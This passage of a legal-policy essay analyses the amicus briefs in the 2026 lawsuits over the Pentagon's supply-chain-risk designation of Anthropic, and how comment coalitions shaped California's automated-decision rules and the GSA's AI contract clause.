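Between the two rounds, on April 8, the court refused the emergency request, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active military conflict. Former service secretaries were well qualified to respond. They could have explained, for example, whether wartime buying normally involves this kind of exclusion, or whether suddenly losing a supplier does more damage in a war. But their new brief was only 21 words longer. According to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026), its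 main argument was that the designation undermined the military's adherence to the rule of law and public confidence in it.

Word counts don't show how much a lawyer rewrote, and the secretaries may have revised their text without lengthening it. The employees' brief looks like a resubmission because it was exactly the same length both times. Resubmitting saves effort, but it misses an expert's best opportunity, which is to answer the doubt a court has just expressed.

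The employees filed again in San Francisco in June, when both sides were asking Judge Lin to rule without a trial. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that they described several risks of lethal weapons that operate without human oversight. By then the judge was mainly reviewing the Pentagon's own record, so they could only help her see which well-known technical problems the Pentagon had failed to consider.

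### The former OpenAI employees in *Musk v. OpenAI*

AI researchers had tried something similar a year earlier in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued to stop it from abandoning that purpose. In April 2025, twelve former employees, most of whom had worked in AI safety, alignment research or policy, asked to file a brief opposing a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of the business. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them.

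While the 2026 signers of the brief for Anthropic gave opinions about their field, the former OpenAI employees could describe what managers had told them about the nonprofit's role when they were deciding whether to work there. One of them, Todor Markov, also gave the court a declaration, a written statement under penalty of perjury. A trial judge can give that more weight than an unsworn brief.

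Markov also told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot if Musk won. By the reasoning about unlikely allies, this makes his support more informative than that of someone with nothing to lose. Still, people who leave a company over its safety practices may already be inclined to oppose it.

Less than four weeks after the twelve filed their brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The company credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Former employees and others had also signed an open letter to those attorneys general that April. Because the attorneys general could block the plan directly, their own concerns and the letter probably mattered more than the brief. The brief may have added to the public pressure, but the timing alone can't show that.

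### When expertise informs a court

In *The Supreme Court and Junk Social Science* (1993), Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig examined how amici used research in the Supreme Court's cases on punitive damages. They found that amici presented the research selectively, leaving out findings and limitations that hurt their side. Rustad had written in defense of punitive damages, so he was not a neutral judge of the business groups' briefs, but anyone can check his main complaint by reading the studies the briefs cited. Two decades later, Larsen found much the same in her broader study of factual claims.

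A scientist's brief in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013) shows how expertise can help a court. The case was about whether a company could patent human genes it had isolated from the body. An appeals court had relied partly on the belief that isolated DNA fragments don't exist in nature. Eric Lander, a geneticist who had helped lead the Human Genome Project, filed a brief supporting neither side that cited published research showing that such fragments do occur naturally, including in the blood. Justice Breyer raised the point at oral argument, and the Court held unanimously that isolating a natural piece of DNA does not make it patentable.

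Lander was correcting a specific fact that mattered to the legal question, and the justices' clerks could look up the research. His reputation helped get the brief read, but nobody had to rely on his reputation to judge the claim. The claims about AI targeting were harder to check because published tests of military systems are scarce, and an engineer who knows how a company's unreleased models fail usually can't disclose the evidence. A judge then has to decide how far to trust the signers, so their reputations matter much more.

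Law professors have debated the same problem. Richard Fallon of Harvard complained in *Scholars' Briefs and the Vocation of a Law Professor* (2012) that many professors sign briefs on subjects they don't know well, and that these briefs often fall short of their scholarly standards. He thought professors should sign only what they could defend as experts. Amanda Frost replied in *In Defense of Scholars' Briefs* (2013) that the briefs help courts and that such strict standards would deprive judges of much of that help.

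Frost's position is reasonable for legal arguments, which judges can check. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor, filed alone in support of Anthropic and argued that the supply chain laws were aimed at hidden threats, not at a vendor negotiating openly. More signatures would not have made his reading of the statutes any better. Fallon's standard makes more sense for facts that a judge can't check, because the signature is then part of the evidence.

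Real experts can also miss the legal question. The Catholic theologians who supported Anthropic used their expertise to explain why their church's teaching favors limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Lin was not deciding whether those limits were wise. At most, the theologians could help show that a company might adopt them out of "caution, not defiance", as they put it.

Fallon's standard would also have improved the employees' brief. The judge could infer little about the signers' expertise from the fact that there were 37 of them. She would have learned more from a short note beside each name saying whether that person had tested AI for targeting, worked with surveillance data, or neither.

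## What two courts did with the briefs in the Anthropic cases

Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, where fifteen amicus briefs supported it and one supported the government. Many of the same groups filed briefs in San Francisco, where Judge Lin ruled for the company twice. Lin cited several of those briefs by docket number, mostly on points that the government did not contest or that she had already decided on other grounds.

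### Who filed

The opening pages of the D.C. Circuit's September opinion list all sixteen briefs.

| Kind of filer | Briefs in the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | TechNet with three other trade associations; the App Association |
| AI company employees | Employees of OpenAI and Google, in their personal capacities |
| Former officials | Service secretaries and retired officers; senior national security officials; Leon Panetta with the Institute for Security and Technology; 149 former judges with the Democracy Defenders Fund |
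| Civil liberties groups | FIRE with EFF, Cato and two others; the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) with the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) |
| Think tanks and scholars | Foundation for American Innovation with other policy groups and writers; Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation; Alan Rozenshtein |
| Investors and businesses | Freedom Economy Business Association with "values-led" investors |
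| Religious groups | Catholic theologians and ethicists; Faith Family Technology Network |
| For the government | Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute |

Twelve of Anthropic's supporters filed in March, when the company was asking for an emergency halt to the designation. The taxpayers' foundation, Panetta's group and the Faith Family Technology Network joined in April. The judges rejected two others, the individual's one-page submission and one from the Human Flag Association, which filed in June, after the hearing.

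Anthropic's supporters were politically varied, although the president called the company "radical left." Cato, the Foundation for American Innovation and the taxpayers' foundation usually argue for free markets. The Freedom Economy Business Association, a conservative business group, shared a brief with the American Federation of Teachers, a labor union, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice.

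Thayer, the only amicus for the government, restated his position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) the day after Lin's August judgment. He agreed with her that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review, but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

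In San Francisco, Anthropic's supporters included Microsoft, the OpenAI and Google employees, former service secretaries and retired officers, trade associations, a nonprofit for small software developers, a group of investors, and FIRE and its partners. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other groups backed neither side. Lin did not mention any brief for the government in either ruling.

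### The March injunction

In March, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the president's government-wide ban on Claude, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and the § 3252 designation. She found that Anthropic was likely to win its claims of retaliation, denial of due process and violation of the Administrative Procedure Act.

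Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the speech was a substantial motive for the government's response, and that the response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech. It argued that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Lin rejected this comparison because the question was what the government would have done if Anthropic had not spoken out. She thought that in a mere contract dispute, the Pentagon would only have stopped using Claude.

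On due process, the judge found that Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted on them. On the statute, she assumed without deciding that an American company could be an "adversary", but read § 3252 as covering hidden sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its notices to Congress did not discuss milder alternatives. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, although Pentagon rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

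Lin cited amici on only one element of these three claims, the discouragement of speech. Otherwise she used them in her account of the facts and in her discussion of the public interest. The table shows each use alongside her August judgment.

| Brief | March order | August judgment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google employees | Facts, discouraged speech, public interest | Facts, discouraged speech |
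| Trade associations | Facts | Facts, discouraged speech |
| Small developers' group | Facts, public interest | No mention |
| Investors | Discouraged speech | No mention |
| Former service secretaries and officers | Public interest | No mention |
| Microsoft | No mention | No mention |

Anthropic would have won the point about discouraged speech without the employees' or investors' briefs, because it was undisputed. In weighing the public interest, Lin began with the likely constitutional violations, which under Ninth Circuit precedent tip the question "decisively" toward the company. She rejected the government's warning about sabotage because her order did not require anyone to keep using Claude. She then wrote that amici had "credibly described" further harms. The former secretaries and officers had warned of damage to "military readiness and operational safety", the AI employees had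 warned of silence among experts, and the small developers had warned of confusion and cost.

By Lin's own reasoning, she would have ruled the same way without the amicus briefs. The harms they described could still matter on appeal. If a higher court rejected the constitutional claims but agreed with Lin about the statute, the public interest would less clearly favor Anthropic, and evidence about other suppliers and the armed forces would matter more.

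Lin seems to have trusted the amici a good deal, considering that nobody had questioned them under oath. But for evidence of harm to Anthropic itself, she relied on the company's sworn statements rather than the amici, including one that three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed just before closing. She also relied on sworn statements about whether Anthropic could access a deployed model. The AI employees could have addressed that question in general terms, but Anthropic's own staff knew how the Pentagon's version worked.

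Lin's introduction contains the most quoted phrase from any of the briefs. She wrote that one amicus had called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder", and added that they might not be murder but would cripple the company. She did not name the amicus or give a docket number for the phrase, though she gave docket numbers for her other quotations. The phrase helped her describe the case to a general reader, but her legal analysis does not depend on it.

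Microsoft was the only large company among the San Francisco filers described above to file in its own name, and Lin never mentioned it. She may still have read its brief closely. She cited the trade associations, whose members wanted to know whether they could keep offering Claude to customers with no military connection, so she may have seen no need to cite a single firm as well.

### The August judgment

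By August the government had handed over the record behind its decisions, and both sides had asked for a ruling without a trial. That month, Lin ruled for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on four of its five claims, although some agencies were not liable because they had done nothing or had taken only temporary steps. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers because, Lin found, it had cited several procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that he had no authority for the order.

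She cited briefs from the AI employees, who now numbered 38, and from the trade associations, which reported terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and member companies that might have to rebuild products they sell to the government. In March she had written that the briefs "support" her finding on discouraged speech, and in August she wrote that they "reinforce" it. She cited no amici in discussing the public interest.

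Lin quoted both groups in "The Undisputed Facts" section of her judgment, which is a little surprising, since unsworn statements in a brief are not evidence. It made no difference here, because the government still did not contest the point the briefs supported. If it had, she would have needed sworn statements from the employees or the associations' members.

The government's own statements helped Anthropic more than any outsider did. In March, Michael had sworn that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. By the summer, government lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the danger was a new version of the model with hidden changes. They also wrote that this danger existed whatever the contract said. Lin took that as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing, which contradicted the government's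 argument that the contract dispute had caused its actions against the company.

She found further contradictions in officials' conduct. Besides Hegseth's clashing threats in February, she cited the government's talks with Anthropic since April about cooperating on Mythos, the company's new model for finding software flaws. An amicus could have pointed out this inconsistency, but the evidence for it came from the parties.

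### The appeals court refuses an emergency halt

The D.C. Circuit first ruled on April 8, thirteen days after Lin's injunction. Anthropic had asked the judges to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused in a short unsigned statement, and none noted a dissent.

The test resembled the one Lin had used, but the judges put off deciding who was likely to win. They called the legal issues "novel and difficult" and said they had found almost no precedent. They based their decision on the balance of harms, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon gets AI during a war.

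The D.C. Circuit admitted twelve amicus briefs in the same order, but the judges discussed none of them in their reasons. They cited an article in the trade publication Digiday suggesting that Anthropic's refusal might turn out to be excellent marketing.

The phrase "a single private company" leaves out most of what the amici had described, since trade associations, small developers and former service secretaries had all written about harm to others. One reason for the omission is that the appeals court was considering a narrower measure, the § 4713 exclusion, which applied to work for the Pentagon. The judges noted that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. Much of the confusion in the industry came from Hegseth's post banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but a government lawyer had by then told Lin that the post had no legal effect.

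Anthropic had also weakened its supporters' case. On March 5, Amodei assured customers that the "vast majority" of them would be "unaffected", and the judges quoted him. A company in this position has to calm its customers, but doing so can make an amicus who describes industry-wide damage look alarmist.

Neither point explains why the judges passed over the former secretaries and officers, who wrote about military readiness. The court counted the military's interest entirely on the government's side without saying why these former officials were wrong. It relied on its usual reluctance to override the Pentagon on national security.

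The judges also thought, unlike Lin, that suspending the designation would force the armed forces to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor". Lin had said that the Pentagon could stop using Claude at any time by ordinary means. Her view seems closer to the facts, since Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The government's best answer is that it often got Claude through contractors, so it needed the designation to keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin replied in August that ordinary procurement rules appear to cover subcontractors too, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo.

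### Three questions for the next round

The April order was useful to anyone planning a second brief because in it the judges asked whether they had jurisdiction, whether the Pentagon had yet taken any specific procurement action they could review, and whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Supporting briefs were due in two weeks.

AI researchers could have helped answer the third question by explaining in general terms how developers build a behavior into a model, how well a buyer's tests can detect it, and why a delivered model does not change by itself. But the employees appear to have resubmitted their March brief, and judging by word counts on the D.C. Circuit's docket, most other amici changed little in theirs. The brief by ACLU and CDT (2026), the longest in each round, grew by ten words, and Rozenshtein's grew by three.

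The Industry Trade Associations were the exception, and their brief grew from 2,459 words to 5,961. Lin was also still considering these groups' arguments in August, when her reasoning no longer drew on most of the other amici. They had members with current contracts and kept getting new facts to report, while retired officers and civil liberties lawyers had mostly made their point the first time.

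After the hearing, the judges asked for more briefs in May and again in June, when they combined the case with a second petition from Anthropic. They addressed both requests only to the parties, so outsiders had no part in answering the court's last questions before it ruled.

### The September ruling

At the May 19 hearing, Katsas and Rao both questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth on supply risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson sharply criticized the designation.

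On September 25 the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Katsas, in an opinion joined by Rao, held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, because it was his responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology.

Deference alone could not decide the case, because Hegseth's power depends on how the statute defines a supply chain risk. Besides sabotage, § 4713 covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. The words "manipulate" and "deny" matter most for an AI company. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does, in a loose sense, "manipulate" its design, and a refusal can "deny" the user a function. If the words are that broad, the law could cover Anthropic because it openly trains its models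 to refuse tasks, or because it might quietly add more refusals.

On the narrower reading, "otherwise manipulate" should mean hostile acts of the same general kind as sabotage, because it ends a list that starts with that word. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both argued for a version of this. Lin had read § 3252 similarly, although that law includes the word "adversary", which supports the narrower reading.

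The narrower reading seems better. Every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and every buyer has trouble inspecting how they work. If those facts are enough to meet the definition, it covers the whole industry, and the only real limit is whether the secretary trusts a particular supplier. The majority's position is easier to defend if § 4713 is simply a power to choose suppliers, since nobody has a right to sell to the Pentagon. But Congress also required a finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security. That requirement has little effect if judges defer on both what counts as a risk and whether exclusion is necessary.

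Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic fit the statute's definition. Several amici had argued the same thing, but so had Anthropic, at greater length. Her agreement is therefore weak evidence that the amici influenced her.

The D.C. Circuit routinely names the lawyers and amici in a case, whether or not the judges found the briefs useful, so the list of amici at the front of the opinion is not evidence of influence either.

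Within a week, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of four trade associations that had filed together as amici, responded to the ruling with *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It criticized the ruling for widening the range of conduct that can make a supplier a risk and for leaving contractors less sure of where they stand.

### What the contrast can show

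The two cases involved the same dispute and many of the same briefs and had opposite results, but they differed in too many other ways to show what effect the briefs had. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government could not defend, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the Pentagon's decision about its own suppliers. The statutes had different definitions. On the constitutional claims, Lin could consider sworn statements from outside the Pentagon's file. She also heard the government's lawyer answer "I don't know" when asked why Hegseth had announced a ban with no legal effect.

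The courts also assessed harm to speech differently. Lin treated a violation of the right to free speech as an irreparable injury in itself and did not require Anthropic to show that it had stopped speaking. In April, the D.C. Circuit judges noted that Anthropic had not shown any loss of speech during the lawsuit, so they treated its injury as financial. The employees' account of frightened colleagues fit Lin's approach but was of little use to the D.C. Circuit judges, who looked only at whether Anthropic had stopped speaking.

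Someone who knew only the judges' records could have guessed three of the four votes without reading the briefs. President Biden appointed Lin, and in November 2025 she blocked the Trump administration from using funding cuts and fines to pressure the University of California, partly on free speech grounds. President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, who had both worked in his administration. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* describes them as leaning heavily toward national security concerns in the past. In August 2025, they threw out a trial judge's finding that officials had probably committed contempt over deportation flights to El Salvador.

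Henderson's vote was the hard one to predict. President George H. W. Bush appointed her to the court, and in 2020 she joined Rao in ordering a trial judge to drop the prosecution of Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, as the Justice Department wanted. But in March 2025 she voted against the administration over its use of a wartime law to deport Venezuelans. By the logic of unlikely allies, her criticism of the designation is more informative than Lin's. If a brief changed any vote in these cases, it was probably hers, although Anthropic's own arguments are enough to explain her vote.

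The conservative groups on Anthropic's side did not win over Katsas or Rao. One case cannot refute Manzi and Hall's finding about such allies, which concerned small changes in probability across thousands of votes, but it does show that such a change matters little when a judge starts out strongly inclined the other way. The count of fifteen briefs to one did not help either, which is consistent with Kearney and Merrill's results for large numbers of unopposed briefs.

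Comparing one judge's use of briefs over time is more informative than comparing the courts. Lin used five identified briefs in March, when she had little other information about how the measures affected anyone but Anthropic and its customers, and two in August, when she had the government's file and its lawyers' concessions. This change is consistent with outsiders' facts mainly filling gaps early in a case.

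### Rehearing and the Ninth Circuit

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which requires a majority vote. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the Flynn case, the full court overturned the order that Rao and Henderson had supported.

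Three reversals are a weak basis for a forecast, because they leave out the cases in which the full court let such rulings stand. Courts of appeals rehear very few cases as a full court. Still, Anthropic's chances are much better than the average petitioner's, because the ruling was split, the statute is new to the courts, and Democratic presidents appointed most of the active judges.

The company also has a useful precedent from the same court. In August, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given the Chinese sensor maker Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision nine days later. The government can reply that § 4713 allows the secretary to delay notice in urgent cases, and the Hesai judges left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

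Outsiders may have more influence at the rehearing stage than they had earlier because the court can choose whether to rehear the case, much as the Supreme Court chooses which petitions to grant. Contractors' uncertainty about the September ruling would help show that the ruling matters beyond the parties. But the federal appellate rules make filing harder at this stage. Private amici need the court's permission even if both parties consent, and their briefs cannot exceed 2,600 words.

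The San Francisco case has gone more slowly on appeal. The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but never asked for an emergency order to suspend it. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it did. Lin's August judgment has left little for the appeal to decide, because its permanent injunction replaces the preliminary one.

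An appeal from the August judgment would put the retaliation claim before judges who are not bound by the D.C. Circuit. They could affirm Lin without contradicting Katsas's reading of § 4713, because she applied a different statute and ruled on much broader measures. Both decisions stand for now, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under § 4713, but the government cannot enforce the § 3252 designation, the wider ban across federal agencies or Hegseth's boycott.

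## Whether coalitions change agency rules

In April the D.C. Circuit accepted twelve amicus briefs in Anthropic's case but discussed none of them when it explained its decision. If a federal agency writes a rule without discussing any of the public comments it received, a court may strike the rule down.

### Why an agency has to answer

An agency must answer only significant comments, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were correct. It can reject a comment's point, but it has to explain why. The number of people who make the point has no legal weight, so ten thousand copies of a form letter may need only one answer.

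In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the Environmental Protection Agency's single air pollution plan for 23 states. Some commenters had questioned whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and court rulings soon removed about half of them. The Court found that the agency had probably not answered this concern adequately. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, doubted that anyone had clearly raised it.

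A comment also becomes part of the administrative record, so a judge can consider the facts in it if somebody later sues. The software firms that wrote to the courts about the Anthropic blacklist were too late to add facts to that record.

Commenters find it easier to get a provision cut than to get one added. Courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, and an agency that goes further has to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

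### Lobbying before the proposal and after the comments

Agencies usually make their main choices before they publish anything. By the time they publish, staff have picked an approach and defended it to their own lawyers and superiors, so they have good reasons not to start over. A comparison of documents from seven federal agencies and interviews with people who lobbied them suggest that private conversations before publication sometimes change what an agency proposes.

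The political scientist Brian Libgober used share prices, rather than changes in a rule's text, to measure the value of such access. In a 2020 article on the Federal Reserve, he reported that firms that had met with its officials tended to beat the stock market when the Fed announced new policies. Many of the meetings took place before the Fed asked for public comment. Share prices are a good measure of what investors think a rule is worth to a company, but the rules may have suited these firms even without the meetings.

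Lobbyists can also try to change rules after the comment period, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews the more important ones. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules during it. The association was particularly clear for business lobbying, according to a summary published by LSE (2015). Controversial rules attract lobbyists and probably also get more editing from the White House, which could produce some of this pattern. Haeder and Yackee tried to correct for this with a selection model, a statistical method for samples that are not random, but its results are reliable only if its assumptions about how the sample was selected are sound.

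### What researchers found in the comments

In a 2006 study, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with the final rules. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters had asked for, but did not do so for other commenters.

This is better evidence of influence than a count of court victories because it measures changes between two versions of the same text. But an agency that expects a fight may propose more than it wants and then give some of it up. The companies that complained will then look influential, although they got only what the agency had planned to concede. Libgober addressed this problem in another 2020 article, *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking*. Agencies choose proposals with the likely objectors in mind, and the objectors then decide whether to comment.

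In 2012, David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee combined a survey of lobbying groups with a comparison of regulatory texts. They linked a coalition's influence to its size and to how much its members agreed on a message. Selection could also explain much of this link, because a modest, popular request attracts more signatures and less disagreement than a radical one, and an agency is more likely to grant it.

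Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments cosigned by multiple organizations on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored the recommendations of coalitions that contained different kinds of organizations, but not those of coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business interests. The bipartisan result resembles findings on the Supreme Court, where ideologically mixed groups of filers had no independent effect. The business result seems to conflict with Yackee and Yackee, but both studies can be right, because companies often comment alone and a trade association may not need partners. *Power to the partner*, Dwidar's dissertation on comments by more than 12,000 organizations, found that advocates for minorities often lobbied together, and her later work concluded that this helped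 only some kinds of coalitions.

Money probably matters as well. In *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, Daniel Carpenter, Libgober, Devin Judge-Lord and several colleagues studied comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation. Richer organizations were more likely to comment, and agencies were more likely to adopt their wording. This seems to be partly because richer organizations can afford more sophisticated legal and technical comments. They may also ask for small fixes that agencies are glad to make.

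Mass campaigns are harder to assess. In *Public Pressure*, a dissertation chapter, Judge-Lord found that most commenters supported the Obama administration's draft policies and opposed the Trump administration's, which reflected the politics of the groups that organize campaigns. The number of letters an agency receives therefore mostly reflects who organized. For another chapter, *Policy Influence*, he hand-coded whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted in a random sample of rules. He also compared organizations with themselves over time, which is a better design than comparing rich groups with poor ones but can't fully correct for how groups choose which rules to campaign on.

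### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency published proposed rules on November 22, 2024 for automated decision-making technology, meaning software that makes important decisions about people, for example in hiring. It took comments until February 19, 2025, and spent most of that year finishing the rules. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) told the agency that the draft exceeded its legal authority and interfered with work that belonged to the legislature and the governor.

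The California Privacy Protection Agency published a much narrower version on May 9. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists the changes, which the agency attributes to public comments and its own further thinking.

- It deleted the definitions of "artificial intelligence", "deepfake" and "behavioral advertising", and dropped references to generative models from the list of activities that require a risk assessment.
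- Businesses no longer had to record how they had evaluated their decision-making software. The agency now described policies to keep the software accurate and free of unlawful discrimination as something a business "may consider".
- The cybersecurity audit requirements would now phase in between January 2027 and April 2030, and companies' boards no longer had to sign off on the audits.

The agency also narrowed its definition of the technology. According to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, people could now apparently opt out only when software fully replaced a human's judgment. The group worried that companies would put a human in charge in name only.

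A second round of comments ran until June 2. Consumer Reports (2025) asked the agency to restore several protections it had cut, including a duty to check whether software that profiles people by their bodies works and whether it discriminates. The Entertainment Software Association, in a letter that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) published, praised the "significant improvements" and asked for more. The agency received 575 pages from 70 commenters in this round but made no further substantive changes. The California Privacy Protection Agency's 141-page *FSOR Appendix B* contains its replies. The board adopted the rules on July 24.

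Business groups got more than consumer groups did, as Yackee and Yackee would have predicted, but it is less clear how much of this came from the comments. Governor Gavin Newsom and some two dozen legislators had also pressed the agency that spring. CalChamber complained in July that their requests had "fallen on deaf ears", but it had good reason to say so while it still wanted more. The first round of comments and the political pressure both came before the May version, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Companies also lost on the basic question. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* still lists opt-outs and appeals for major decisions among the requirements.

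### The federal contract clause on AI

One week after the blacklist, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, took up the issue behind the Anthropic dispute. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on March 6, would have required sellers to license their AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the systems from refusing tasks because of a company's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the company to retrain its model. Under this clause, Anthropic would have had to drop its usage restrictions but could have kept the refusals its model learned in training.

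GSA attached the draft clause to a routine update of its standing contracts instead of using notice and comment, and allowed two weeks for feedback. After companies asked for more time, it extended the deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of that update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

The people who objected to the license had little else in common. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that the Chamber supported the aim of freeing agencies from "unnecessary constraints from industry", but he warned that agencies could put a system to uses it was never built or tested for and leave the company liable. His *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026) asked for a license that matched the system's documented abilities and commercial terms. Four civil liberties groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project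 and EPIC (2026), argued that the terms would force companies to remove safeguards and would drive responsible companies away. A coalition of civil rights groups feared AI surveillance that no existing law clearly forbids. Its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026) asked GSA to list banned uses and to let developers set specific limits of their own.

By the logic of unlikely allies, the Chamber's letter was probably the most informative, because it objected to a provision whose purpose it endorsed.

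On June 17, GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register that dropped both terms. The license now covered only the work described in each contract (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). A second round drew more than 75 comments by August, including some from Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Around October 1, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking.

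| Term in the March draft | What commenters wanted | What GSA did |
|---|---|---|
| License for "any lawful Government purpose" | A narrower license, or a list of banned uses | Limited the license to the contract's scope (June) |
| No refusals based on company policy | Room for companies to keep their safeguards | Removed the term (June) |
| Rules for AI that is incidental to a contract | An exemption | Added one (June) |
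| Ban on all foreign AI components | Clearer or looser limits | Told contractors to "maximize" use of US-controlled models (June) |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Removal, or objective criteria | Made the duty stricter (June), then mostly removed it (October) |
| Contractor answers for every AI supplier | Duties only for firms that control the system or handle the data | Passed duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data (October) |

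Every group that asked GSA to remove the broad license got what it wanted. The civil rights coalition's request to add a list of banned uses apparently failed, since law firms' summaries of the June draft mention no such list.

The strongest sign that a particular outsider changed the text comes from one expert, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University. At a listening session in July, she proposed a three-part test for protected government data: whether the information was tied to government use, whether it revealed how the government operates, and whether someone could work that out from several records together. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) points out that the October clause contains a new definition with nearly the same parts. Nvidia's comment that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship" also matches the final treatment of subcontractors,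 although other commenters had made similar points.

The reason GSA changed the license is less certain. GSA had not committed to formal rulemaking, and it said in its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that it was gathering feedback before deciding what to do next. It therefore probably had little fear that a judge would strike down the clause over an unanswered comment. Commercial pressure is a better explanation, because GSA needs companies to sell through its contracts and several warned that they might sell to the government elsewhere. Judge Lin's injunction of March 26 also came between the two drafts and may have made the "any lawful" language less attractive to GSA's lawyers. GSA may also have opened with a demand it expected to drop.

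Pressure had a limited effect on the "unbiased AI principles", which GSA could not simply abandon because they came from an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The Chamber and the civil liberties groups both criticized the language in April, but GSA tightened it in June by requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance instead of making "commercial efforts". In October it replaced most of this with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. But according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can now suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed a suspension only until the company fixed the problem.

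The final clause is better for companies with usage restrictions than the March draft was, but it does not protect those restrictions. It overrides any company policy or terms of service that conflict with it, as Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026). An agency could also write a disputed use into the contract, and a company that objected would have to turn down the work. The clause covers only GSA's contracts, so it did not affect Hegseth's January order that the Pentagon's own AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

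GSA dropped the license before the June Federal Register notice, so a comparison of only that notice with the October clause would miss the change that mattered most for AI safeguards. This is a reason to think the studies of formal comment periods understate what outsiders achieve.

### Agencies and courts compared

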